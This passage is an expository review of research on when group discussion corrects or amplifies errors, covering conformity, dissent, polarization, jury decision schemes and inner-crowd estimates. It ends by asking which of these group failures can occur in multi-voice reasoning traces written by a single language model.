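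Asch's experiments in the 1950s measured how much a majority sways people when it offers no arguments. Each participant sat with people who were secretly working for Asch, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. Participants repeated it in about 37% of those rounds, though people judging alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the participants never gave in.

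A person can yield to a majority in public without changing their mind. When Asch let participants write their answers down while the others answered aloud, errors fell by about two thirds, so most of the yielding seems to have been only public. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had known the majority was wrong but had not wanted to stand out. Others had concluded that their own eyesight was at fault. One ally who gave the right answer cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level.

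A group loses a correct answer when the only member who holds it yields to the others. That member may still believe the answer but not say so, or may really change their mind, so that nobody holds it any more. The students in Rothmund's experiment made their choices on individual questionnaires, so their deference to a supposed majority was probably closer to a real change of mind.

Asch's basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. But the task gives participants nothing to discuss, so while it demonstrates the pressure of a unanimous majority, we can learn little from it about how a group weighs evidence.

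Janis proposed a broader theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He studied American policy failures, including the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that a close-knit group will start to value agreement above accuracy when it is under stress, cut off from outside advice and led by someone with a clear preference. Its members keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and pressure anyone who objects. As a result, the group considers few alternatives and doesn't return to those it has rejected.

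Later reviews, including Aldag and Fuller's *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), found little experimental support for this theory as a whole. Esser's review of 25 years of research (1998) found no consistent effect of cohesion, which Janis had put at the centre. There was more support for an effect of leadership, as groups whose leader argued for an option at the start tended to discuss fewer alternatives.

Another problem with the case studies is that Janis knew how each decision had turned out when he analysed it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues make a related point about later studies in which people rated past decisions from memory or records. Raters who believe that good groups argue may remember or find more argument in the groups that succeeded. The weakness of Janis's theory doesn't count against the simpler findings about majorities, because group members can silence their doubts and rush to agree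 even when some of his conditions are absent.

Groups can also change their habits. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) in which groups with a norm of critical thinking did better on a hidden profile than groups with a norm of consensus. In their own studies, Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their hiring decision had gone badly wrong and to explain why. This improved the exchange of information and the final decisions.

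### When dissent helps

Stasser and Titus split some groups between B and C because they expected disagreement to make groups share more information, but it did not help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspected that the manipulation was too indirect, because it controlled the facts members received but not the preferences they formed. They therefore asked people for their preferences first, then assigned them to groups based on their answers.

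In one experiment, 135 groups of three acted as a committee choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. In all but 19 groups, each member received only part of this information, which made the other three candidates look better. When all three members began with the same wrong preference, 2 of 28 groups chose the best candidate (7%). When members disagreed but were all wrong, 12 of 46 did (26%). When members disagreed and one favoured the best candidate, 26 of 42 did (62%). All 19 groups with full information chose the best candidate.

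Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer, although the evidence for that case is fairly weak (p = 0.044). Groups with dissent talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups without it. The analysis suggests that groups with dissent did better because they spent more time on the best candidate. Their longer and fuller discussion explained the improvement better than a fairer balance between shared and private facts did. It made no difference whether the group was split two against one or three ways.

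The 62% figure may be somewhat inflated because the researchers could not randomly assign who preferred the best candidate. Only about one person in nine did so on the basis of partial information, and those people may have been better judges, or more persuasive, than the rest. Even so, 38% of the groups with such a member chose another candidate, even though that member may have argued for the best one.

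An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers was less encouraging. Groups with a single dissenter solved the hidden profile only 5% of the time, compared with 50% when all three members preferred different candidates. There were only three candidates, so a three-way split always included a supporter of the right one. The difference between the two experiments suggests that a lone dissenter is not a reliable remedy. All these dissenters believed what they argued, unlike a devil's advocate.

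Research on minority influence began in 1969, when Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux reversed Asch's arrangement by making the confederates the minority. They placed two confederates in groups with four real participants and showed everyone blue slides. When both confederates called every slide green, the participants said "green" in 8.4% of their answers. That rate fell to 1.25% when the confederates said "green" only two thirds of the time, and it was 0.25% without confederates. A consistent minority therefore had some influence, but far less than Asch's majorities.

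Moscovici argued that a majority mostly produces outward compliance, while a minority makes people examine the issue and may change what they privately believe. Wood and colleagues combined 97 experiments in 1994 and found support for part of this. Minorities had less effect than majorities on what people said in public, and had the most influence on private and indirect measures, such as opinions on a related issue. Moscovici's boldest claim was that a minority could alter the colour people saw, which he tested using the after-image that follows a coloured slide. Several attempts to replicate that result failed.

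Nemeth argued that a dissenting minority makes people think more widely about a problem, so they may find an answer that neither side had proposed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite experiments in which people exposed to a minority view produced more and better solutions. However, they note that reading a dissenting opinion may affect people differently from arguing with the person who holds it.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' results fit Nemeth's account in one respect, because divided groups sometimes found a candidate whom none of their members had preferred. But if a minority helps mainly by opening the majority's minds, majority members should have learned more from the discussion or shown less bias than the dissenter. They found no significant difference on either measure.

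## When does human discussion amplify errors, and when does it correct them?

Discussion tends to strengthen the position that already has the most support in a group, or the one that members find easiest to defend. It therefore corrects errors when the right answer has one of these advantages and amplifies them when a wrong answer does. Hidden-profile tasks are designed to give a wrong answer the advantage. Research on political opinions, juries, reasoning problems and numerical estimates covers a wider range of cases.

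### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

In a 1969 experiment, Moscovici and Zavalloni had small groups in France discuss their president and American foreign aid. The participants began by liking the president and mildly distrusting American intentions. After talking, they liked the president more and distrusted the Americans much more (Sunstein, 2009). Discussion had strengthened whichever leaning they started with, rather than just making them more positive or more negative in general.

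In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) found the same pattern in political discussion among 63 Colorado citizens. Separate groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. These questions have no agreed right answer, so a shift alone doesn't show error, but if there is a right position, the two sides can't both have been moving toward it.

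Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion can make a group's members more extreme. The first is that members of a group that leans one way know more arguments for that side than for the other, but each member knows only some of them. When they talk, most of the arguments that are new to any one person favour the side that person already preferred. Members can therefore become more extreme even if everyone weighs the arguments sensibly.

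The second explanation is social comparison. People like to hold the view their group admires at least as firmly as the average member does. In discussion they learn that others hold it more firmly than they had assumed, so they take a firmer position themselves.

The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when people answer anonymously after discussion. If arguments have changed people's minds, the shift should remain, but if people only want to look good to the others, it should shrink or vanish. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, report that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after discussion, so wanting to look good does not fully explain the shift.

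That doesn't rule out social comparison, though. People may come to believe privately what they first said to fit in, or may want to see themselves as good members of the group. A cleaner test is to give people the others' arguments without their positions, or the positions without the arguments. Isenberg reviewed such experiments in 1986 and concluded that social comparison and arguments both have an effect, and that the effect of arguments is usually larger.

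### Deliberative polls

If lopsided arguments and the wish to fit in cause polarization, a discussion designed to limit both should polarize less. The political scientist James Fishkin developed such a design, the Deliberative Poll. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and assign people at random to small groups, so most groups contain a mix of views. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, hold discussions with a moderator present and question a panel of experts. They don't have to reach a joint decision, and moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they favour. They fill in confidential questionnaires before and after the process.

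The largest analysis covers 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. It includes 2,601 cases, each consisting of one group's discussion of one issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, the average group moved 0.022 towards the middle. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of cases. Opinions within a group drew closer together in 60% of cases, but usually by very little. Groups also did not drift towards the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members. Individual participants changed their views by about 0.2 on average, but not in a consistent direction relative to where their group began.

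The analysts, who include developers of the method, take this as a sign that participants were weighing the merits of the arguments. That is plausible, but random error in a group's first answers could also explain slight moderation, because a group that looks one-sided at the start will tend to drift back towards the middle anyway. Such error could hardly hide strong polarization, though. The direction in which a group moves, towards the middle or away from it, also doesn't show whether its answers are accurate.

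Opinions can also change a good deal even when the average shift is near zero. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to participants selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and suggests that standard measures of polarization may miss the resulting complex patterns.

It is also hard to tell which part of the design matters. Sunstein (2000), who regards polarization as a general regularity, accepts that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize and credits the setting and the materials. The analysts also credit the random mixing, the lack of a joint decision and the ban on public votes. Deliberative Polls have all of these features, so comparing them with ordinary discussions can't separate their effects.

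### Bias and the decision rule

Political opinions have no settled standard for what counts as a mistake. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, instead examined biases that do have a defensible standard of correct judgement, and asked whether groups or individuals are more prone to them. They found fewer than 30 studies that made the comparison directly, covering 15 biases, seven of which had only one study each. Most commonly, groups were more biased than individuals, but this result did not predominate. In other studies groups were less biased or equally biased, and the results sometimes conflicted even for the same bias.

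To explain this, Kerr and colleagues used a model that links individual judgements to group decisions in two steps. The first calculates how often a group will start with each possible split of opinion, given how common each opinion is among individuals. The second applies a decision scheme, which gives the probability of each group decision for each starting split. Under a majority scheme, for example, a jury that starts at seven to four for conviction will convict. The scheme summarises everything that happens between the first opinions and the decision, including persuasion and conformity, so it need not be a formal voting rule.

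A majority scheme makes popular opinions more popular among groups than they were among individuals. Kerr and colleagues illustrate this with the 1992 American presidential election, in which a lead of six points among voters became a lead of 37 points in the electoral college, because nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate with the most votes. Group decisions can therefore polarize even if nobody persuades anybody.

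What this does to a bias depends on where individuals start. Suppose that jurors who have seen hostile news coverage are ten percentage points more likely to convict than jurors who have not. The law tells both to ignore the coverage, so the gap between them measures the bias. For juries of 11, a size that avoids ties, the model gives these conviction rates:

| How the jury decides | Balanced evidence: 45% of jurors convict without the coverage, 55% with it | Weak evidence: 5% of jurors convict without the coverage, 15% with it |
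|---|---|---|
| The majority's verdict wins | 37% and 63% of juries (gap of 27 points) | Almost 0% and 0.3% of juries (gap of 0.3 points) |
| Any verdict with at least one supporter is equally likely to win | 49.9% and 50.1% of juries (gap of 0.1 points) | 22% and 42% of juries (gap of 20 points) |

When the evidence is balanced, the coverage tips many juries from one majority to the other, so a majority scheme nearly triples the bias. When the evidence is weak, the coverage adds a few votes for conviction to juries that will acquit anyway, so a majority scheme almost eliminates the bias. The second scheme reverses both results, but researchers have seen it only in a few unusual tasks, and it may arise when members care little about the outcome. Majority schemes are much more common, especially where no answer is clearly right.

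This model casts doubt on one of the best-known results in favour of juries. Kaplan and Miller (1978) showed mock jurors a trial in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, jurors rated the defendant as guiltier when the defence lawyer had been obnoxious. After ten minutes of discussion, this bias was no longer detectable. Kaplan argued that jurors talk mostly about legitimate evidence, which crowds out their irrelevant reactions. But Kaplan and Miller had made the evidence either strong or weak, and in such lopsided cases a majority scheme would shrink the bias whatever the jurors talked about.

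MacCoun (1990) found the opposite in a less lopsided case. Mock jurors were 12 percentage points more likely to convict an unattractive defendant than an attractive one, and among four-person juries the difference was 18 points. Part of the increase may have come from the discussion. Among juries that started evenly split, all four judging the attractive defendant acquitted, compared with three of the ten judging the unattractive one. These samples are tiny, but the results suggest that irrelevant information can make one side easier to argue, as well as change how many people start on each side.

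The model has a different implication when individuals ignore a relevant fact. Their first opinions are the same with or without it, so any fixed scheme for combining those opinions produces the same group decision either way. The group can use the fact only if discussion changes how people treat it. In a study by Wright and colleagues (1990), individuals explaining someone's behaviour ignored how many other people had behaved in the same way, but groups took it into account. Reading a transcript of another group's discussion was enough to produce the improvement.

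### When the truth wins

Discussion helps most on problems whose answer one person can prove to another. The standard example is the Wason card task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most people choose A, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the 4 can't break it whatever letter is on the other side.

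Moshman and Geil (1998) gave this task to students working alone or in groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. The simplest explanation is that "truth wins", so one member with the answer is enough. But if 9% of people can solve the task, the chance that a group contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38 for five people, and 1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 0.43 for six.

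The groups did far better than that. The individual rate comes from only 32 people, so the true figure could be higher, but it would have to be more than double to close the gap. Some groups seem to have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start, perhaps because one person saw why the 4 was useless and another saw why the 7 mattered.

Laughlin and Ellis (1986), whose account Kerr and colleagues adopt, set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable in this way:

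- The members share a system for judging answers, such as the rules of arithmetic.
- The group has enough information to find the answer.
- Members who haven't found the answer can recognise it when someone presents it.
- Those who have found it are able and willing to explain it, and have time to do so.

Hidden profiles fail the third condition badly, since no single fact about a job applicant proves that the applicant is best.

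The first condition requires only that members agree on how to judge answers, and they can agree on a faulty method. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins (1990) studied the conjunction error, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They tested people individually and then in groups of four. When only one member had made the error individually, 58% of the groups made it, and when three had, 73% did. Even when no member had made it, 37% of the groups did, although there were only 16 such cases. The argument for the wrong answer was evidently more appealing, so a minority that held it could often win.

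### Averaging several discussions

Numerical estimates fall between these extremes, because there is a right answer but people can't usually prove it to each other. An average of many estimates is often very accurate, provided that individual errors differ enough to cancel out. Discussion would seem to threaten this, since it tends to reduce diversity and independence, as Mercier and Claidière note in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*

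Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people to estimate quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between rounds, some participants saw their group's average, some saw every estimate, and some saw neither. Estimates drew closer together among those who saw others' answers, but the group's average did not become more accurate. Participants also became more confident, so the group would have looked more reliable to an outsider.

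In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) got a much better result from actual conversation. They asked an auditorium of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The audience then formed groups of five and spent one minute per question agreeing on answers to four of them. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial estimates. A second guess without discussion improved the crowd's average by less than 3%, so more time to think doesn't explain the gain.

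The benefit did not show up in every comparison. One group's answer was no more accurate than the plain average of five people's first estimates, and two groups did no better than ten people. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups. A little arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose that group answers share an average error of B and vary around it with variance V. The average of m independent groups then has an expected squared error of

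B² + V/m.

Discussion reduced the shared error (B) but increased the spread between groups' answers (V), an increase that Navajas and colleagues connect with group polarization. For a single group, the extra spread can offset the gain. Averaging the answers of m groups reduces the error from spread to V/m, so the smaller B matters more. Averaging 1,400 separate individuals also makes their V/m negligible, but averaging cannot remove the error they all share.

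What happened in that minute of conversation is less certain. Navajas and colleagues found that the real groups beat all seven simple ways they simulated of combining the first estimates, including taking the median and giving more weight to confident members. In a second experiment with 100 people, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average as a description of how they had reached agreement, higher than any other method. But people may well prefer to describe themselves as reasoning.

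The two studies differ in whether people met face to face and whether the researchers combined separate groups, as well as in whether people exchanged reasons or bare numbers, so we can't attribute their different results to the exchange of reasons alone. An earlier study by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) had also found that feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments, and *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) describes Lorenz's result as surprising for that reason.

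### The argumentative theory

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed a single explanation for many of these results, which is that reasoning evolved mainly to find arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate their arguments. On this view, people's tendency to search mostly for points in favour of their own side is not a defect, because a speaker who wants to persuade has little use for the opposing case, and listeners who disagree will supply it. People are more demanding when they evaluate others' arguments, especially for conclusions they don't like.

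The theory predicts that someone who already holds an opinion will mostly collect support for it when reasoning alone. A group that agrees will do the same together and become more extreme. A group that disagrees but wants the right answer should do well, because its members divide the work of making each case and all check the results. The Wason groups and the Colorado groups both fit these predictions.

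The main objection is that evidence about how well people reason now doesn't establish what reasoning evolved to do. People also reason alone, for instance when they plan a journey or trace a fault in a machine, and an ability that evolved for such purposes could still be biased and benefit from other people's criticism. Groups might also do well on the Wason task just because they pool partial insights. But even if the claim about evolution is wrong, reasoning does seem to work better when someone with a different view checks it.

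### Which conditions matter

Discussion's effect on errors depends most on whether members can recognise a right answer when they hear it. If they can, one person with the answer may be enough, and a group can even assemble it from parts. Otherwise, the group will mostly follow its majority, so the outcome depends on whether the majority is right. Kerr and colleagues conclude from this that teaching a sound principle of judgement to most members, though not necessarily all, should make the group apply it more reliably than individuals do.

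When nobody can prove an answer, it matters more that the arguments come from both sides and that members don't have to defend a position they have already announced. Combining the conclusions of separate discussions also helps because errors that differ between groups partly cancel, though it doesn't correct errors that every group shares.

Exchanging reasons openly doesn't always help a group, because bad arguments can be persuasive too. In an experiment by McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987), groups of three chose between a safe option and a risky one of equal expected value. People tend to prefer the safe option when the choice is described as gains and the risky one when it is described as losses, although the description shouldn't matter. In face-to-face groups, a lone member who favoured the sure gain prevailed over two opponents in five groups out of six, and a lone member who favoured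 the risk prevailed in six out of eight when the choice was described as losses. When the groups communicated by computer, a lone supporter of the sure gain won only one time in four, and there was little sign that the description changed how the groups reached their decisions. The samples are very small, but they suggest that members reinforced each other's bias less when it was harder to argue.

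## What happens when one person argues several sides alone?

A person who argues several sides alone often does a little better than someone who follows a single line of thought, but usually gains less than they would from asking another person. The positions come from one memory and one set of habits, so they tend to share mistakes. Solitary argument is the closest human counterpart of a multi-voice trace. The most precise evidence comes from numerical estimates, because researchers can measure how much each extra guess helps. Studies of written argument mostly measure how people argue, not whether they reach the right answer.

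### Asking oneself twice

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of another person's opinion, and a second guess three weeks later gave roughly a third of it. One likely reason is that people partly forget their first guess during the wait, which makes the second more independent.

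Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get this independence without the wait. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events twice. About half the students just guessed again the second time. The others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too early or too late, and use that to make a new guess.

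Averaging helps most when two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose that an event happened in 1700 and someone first guesses 1710. If the second guess is 1720, the average is 1715, which is no better than picking one of the two at random. If the second guess is 1680, the average is 1695, which is closer than either. In general, if the first guess is too late by *e* years and the second is off by *d* (negative if too early), the average beats the first guess when

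−3e < d < e.

A second guess on the other side of the truth can therefore be almost three times as far off as the first and still improve the average. Herzog and Hertwig compared both kinds of second guess with a guess from another student:

| Guess averaged with the first | Reduction in error | Pairs on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, simply guessing again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
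| Same person, assuming the first guess was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Students who assumed their first guess was wrong, guessed again, and averaged the two guesses got a little over half the benefit of another person's guess. Accuracy improved for 36 of the 50 students who tried this and fell for 12. The gain came from averaging, since the second guesses were not reliably better than the first. Someone who argues against their own answer and then adopts the new one may therefore gain nothing.

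The comparison between the two instructions is disputed. People who simply guess again often repeat their first answer, and a repeated answer cannot improve the average. Critics found that the difference between the instructions disappeared on accuracy measures that don't depend on how often people repeat themselves. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended the method in a reply.

### How many people is one person worth?

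A much larger data set comes from a Dutch casino chain, which held three yearly competitions to guess the number of objects in a transparent container. Van Dolder and van den Assem analysed almost 1.2 million of these guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018). About 60,000 players a year guessed more than once, and the average of their first two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But even the average of ten guesses from one player was slightly less accurate, in expectation, than the average of two guesses from different players.

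To explain this, van Dolder and van den Assem split the error of each guess into three parts:

error = μ + u + v

Here μ is the error that the whole population shares, u is one person's own lasting bias, and v is noise that changes from guess to guess. Let u vary between people with variance τ², and let v vary with variance σ². If one person guesses again and again, the noise averages out but the other two parts stay, so the expected squared error approaches μ² + τ². If T people guess once each, both the noise and the personal biases begin to cancel, and the expected squared error is μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

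T = 1 + σ²/τ².

In the casino data, personal bias varied about twice as much as noise, so T was about 1.5, meaning that an unlimited number of guesses from one person was about as useful as single guesses from 1.5 people. As with the averaged group discussions, μ doesn't shrink with more guesses from one person or with guesses from more people.

The formula assumes that a person's bias stays the same from one guess to the next. Waiting, or deliberately contradicting oneself, may help by changing the knowledge a person uses, and so the bias. In the casino data, averaging two guesses that a player entered together cut the squared error by 16–18% compared with a typical single guess. When more than five weeks separated the guesses, the reduction was about 30%. The players chose when to guess and could talk to others in the meantime, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Steegen,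 Dewitte and colleagues found no benefit from delay when they replicated Vul and Pashler's experiment in a preregistered study, *Measuring the Crowd Within Again* (2014, corrected in 2015).

### Guessing as someone who disagrees

Having people answer as somebody else is another way to change the knowledge they use. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) asked people to make a guess, then guess again as someone they often disagree with would. They reported that, across five preregistered experiments with 6,425 people, averaging these two guesses was more accurate than averaging two ordinary guesses. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, imagining a friend they usually agree with helped no more than an ordinary second guess, which suggests that a second voice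 has to disagree to improve on one.

Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the benefit was illusory. The original analysis had not allowed for the instruction helping on some questions and hurting on others, so a lucky choice of questions could look like a general effect.

*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports three further preregistered experiments, with 2,884 people, that seem to explain the disagreement. The method improved estimates on difficult questions but made them worse on easier ones. Herzog and Hertwig's inequality suggests why. If the first guess is off by 50 years, a second guess can miss by up to 150 years in the opposite direction and still help. If the first guess is off by two years, the second can miss by only six, and a guess made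 by imagining an opponent's view will often miss by more.

How people use the second guess also matters. *From inner diversity to outer crowds* reanalyzes several such data sets to test whether a crowd's average improves when everyone replaces their first guess with the new one. Guesses that people made by contradicting themselves made the crowd less accurate on average. Guesses made from a disagreeing perspective varied more but brought no overall gain. Averaging the first and second guesses could still help, but these results suggest that arguing against oneself mostly changes one's errors without reducing them.

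### Writing out the other side

Many questions have no number to average, so a person has to weigh the arguments. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) examines the tendency to judge evidence by whether it fits an existing belief, which also appears in the hidden-profile experiments. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Some had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

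A second experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality, which they tend to do by looking for signs that the impression is right. Lord and colleagues ran the two experiments with 150 people in total. In both, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also worked. People who want to be fair may not know what they are overlooking, and a specific alternative gives them something to check.

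The method can help experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number that someone has just mentioned. They asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. Experts who first listed arguments against that price were less influenced by it, though it still affected their estimates.

In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, Zavala and Kuhn (2017) used a task closer in form to a multi-voice trace. They gave 60 undergraduates a list of a troubled city's problems and two mayoral candidates' promises. Half the students wrote an essay on the candidates' merits. The other half wrote a debate between two equally expert television commentators, Chuck and Doug, who supported different candidates. Every student then wrote a short television speech for the candidate they preferred.

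The debates compared the candidates more thoroughly than the essays did. Twenty-five of the 30 debates included a comparison that drew on several issues, compared with nine of the 30 essays. The speeches are more interesting because both groups had the same task by then and wrote about the same amount. Students who had written a debate mentioned more of the city's problems than the essay writers did (2.1 on average, against 1.2) and more of the candidates' proposals (3.5 against 2.3). Only 20% of them made an unsupported claim, compared with 60% of the essay writers.

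Zavala and Kuhn also report that the debate group had almost 40 times the odds of criticising a candidate's position. That figure is misleadingly high because it compares criticisms with unsupported claims, which the debate group hardly made. The average numbers of problems and proposals are a better measure of the difference, and they were roughly half to two thirds higher in the debate group.

After the speeches, the students read two historians' conflicting accounts of an invented war. Eight of the essay writers, but none of the debate writers, mostly treated historical knowledge as certain fact. Zavala and Kuhn think that writing a debate made the students more aware that two reasonable accounts can conflict. But they did not test the students beforehand, and they do not claim that any change would last.

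The dialogue form itself may not have caused these differences. Zavala and Kuhn acknowledge that the debate may have been more novel and engaging than the essay. Only the debate writers received an opening line that compared the candidates and were told to produce the best-argued debate they could. An essay assignment with the same demands might have narrowed the gap. The experiment shows that solitary dialogue can make people use more of the available information, but it doesn't show that this leads to better decisions, because the choice between the candidates had no right answer.

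### Why one mind can agree on a wrong answer

Someone who considers several arguments and finds that they all point the same way tends to feel sure of the conclusion. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that when people choose between two answers, a handful of considerations come to mind, including facts, associations and vague hunches. In this model, each consideration favours one answer, and people choose the answer that most of the considerations favour. They are more confident when the considerations agree more consistently.

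Koriat's self-consistency model is a theory of human confidence, in which people sample considerations within a single decision. The machine learning method of the same name instead samples several traces from a model and takes a vote across their finished answers.

In the model, people with similar experience also draw their considerations from much the same pool. Suppose that 70% of the pool favours one answer and that each person draws seven considerations at random. About 87% of people will then choose the popular answer. At least six of the seven considerations will support the popular answer in 33% of draws, and the other answer in only 0.4%. People who choose the unpopular answer will therefore usually have a narrow split, such as four to three, and should feel less confident.

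This calculation does not depend on which answer is right. Suppose people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Sydney is larger and more famous, and most people have heard of it far more often, so several considerations may all favor the wrong city. The model predicts that people who choose Sydney for these reasons will be confident in their answer.

Koriat tested the predictions on 41 people who answered 105 general-knowledge questions, many of them chosen to be misleading. Average confidence was 70.9% in majority answers and 64.6% in minority answers. On questions that nearly everyone answered the same way, the difference reached about 20 percentage points. An earlier paper, *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), reports that on questions where the majority was wrong, people who gave the wrong answer tended to be surer than people who gave the right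 one.

The same pattern appears when people are mostly guessing. Koriat had 100 people match pairs of opposites from unfamiliar languages with their English equivalents, and they were more confident in the matches that most other people chose. Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016) found that people also express majority views more quickly and confidently than minority views. In the model, drawing from a shared pool is enough to produce this difference, without any pressure to conform.

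If the model is right, agreement among one person's arguments mostly indicates that the person, or someone similar, would reach the same answer again. It is good evidence of truth only where people's shared considerations are reliable. The model also implies that several weak considerations can outweigh a decisive one, because it bases confidence on how many considerations fall on each side, whatever their importance. Someone who knows one decisive fact against Sydney and six weak associations in its favour could still feel sure of Sydney. Equal weighting is a simplifying assumption, though, and Koriat accepts that other models of confidence could be adapted to make the same predictions.

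Giving more reasons for an answer can also make people less confident in it. Koriat describes an experiment in which people who had to give four reasons were less confident than people who gave only one. A fourth reason is hard to think of, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that their case is weak.

### Playing a dissenter and being one

A person who argues both sides has to argue at least one of them without believing it. Research on devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against a group's view, suggests that such role-playing reduces the benefit of dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others agreed with them on a low sum. A third person either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued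 for it at the experimenter's request as a devil's advocate. The experimenters wrote all the arguments in advance, and the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical ones.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their first view. Since the arguments were the same, the difference must have come from how people regarded the person making them. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests there is little point in arguing with someone who is only pretending.

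The participants in that experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really believed, so Nemeth and colleagues ran another in which this varied. Some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned view, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some did not know. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions each group produced. A sincere dissenter with no assigned role did better than all three kinds of advocate, even the one who believed the assigned view, so the assignment itself seems to weaken dissent.

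Role-played dissent can still be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups recommend a strategy for a company. Groups with assigned devil's advocates, and groups that had to debate two opposing plans, made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups. Those with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan. Sincere disagreement also helped the hidden-profile groups of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, but a group cannot always find a member who really disagrees.

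These experiments test how people react to someone else playing a part, not what happens when they play it themselves. Nemeth's participants could dismiss the devil's advocate and go on defending their own view. Zavala and Kuhn's students had to make the opposing case themselves, and nobody told them which side to prefer. That may be why an invented debate helped them. But the students could have Chuck and Doug say only what they had read or already knew, whereas a real opponent might have known something else about the city.

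## Which causes of group failure can operate inside a single trace?

Four causes of group failure can operate inside a single trace. Because of how a model generates text, the voices must to some degree depend on earlier text and share the model's mistakes. It is also plausible, though there is little direct evidence, that they imitate people who agree out of politeness or give too much weight to the first answer proposed. Two other causes of failure in human groups, facts that only one member has read and fear of what the others will think, have no direct counterpart in a single trace.

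| Cause in human groups | Can it exist when one model writes every voice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Not for facts in the prompt | Every voice can use the whole prompt, though some facts are less likely to come up |
| Fear of disapproval | No known counterpart | A voice faces no consequences for disagreeing |
| Imitation of polite agreement | Possible | Models learn from text in which people give way to each other |
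| Weight given to a first preference | Possible | An early answer becomes part of the text that the model continues |
| Dependence on earlier text | Certain | The model generates each token from the text before it |
| Common error | Certain | One set of parameters produces every voice |

### Facts that every voice can see

Stasser proposed a simple model of why shared facts dominate a discussion. Each member who knows a fact has the same chance *p* of mentioning it. If *n* members know it and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them brings it up is

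1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

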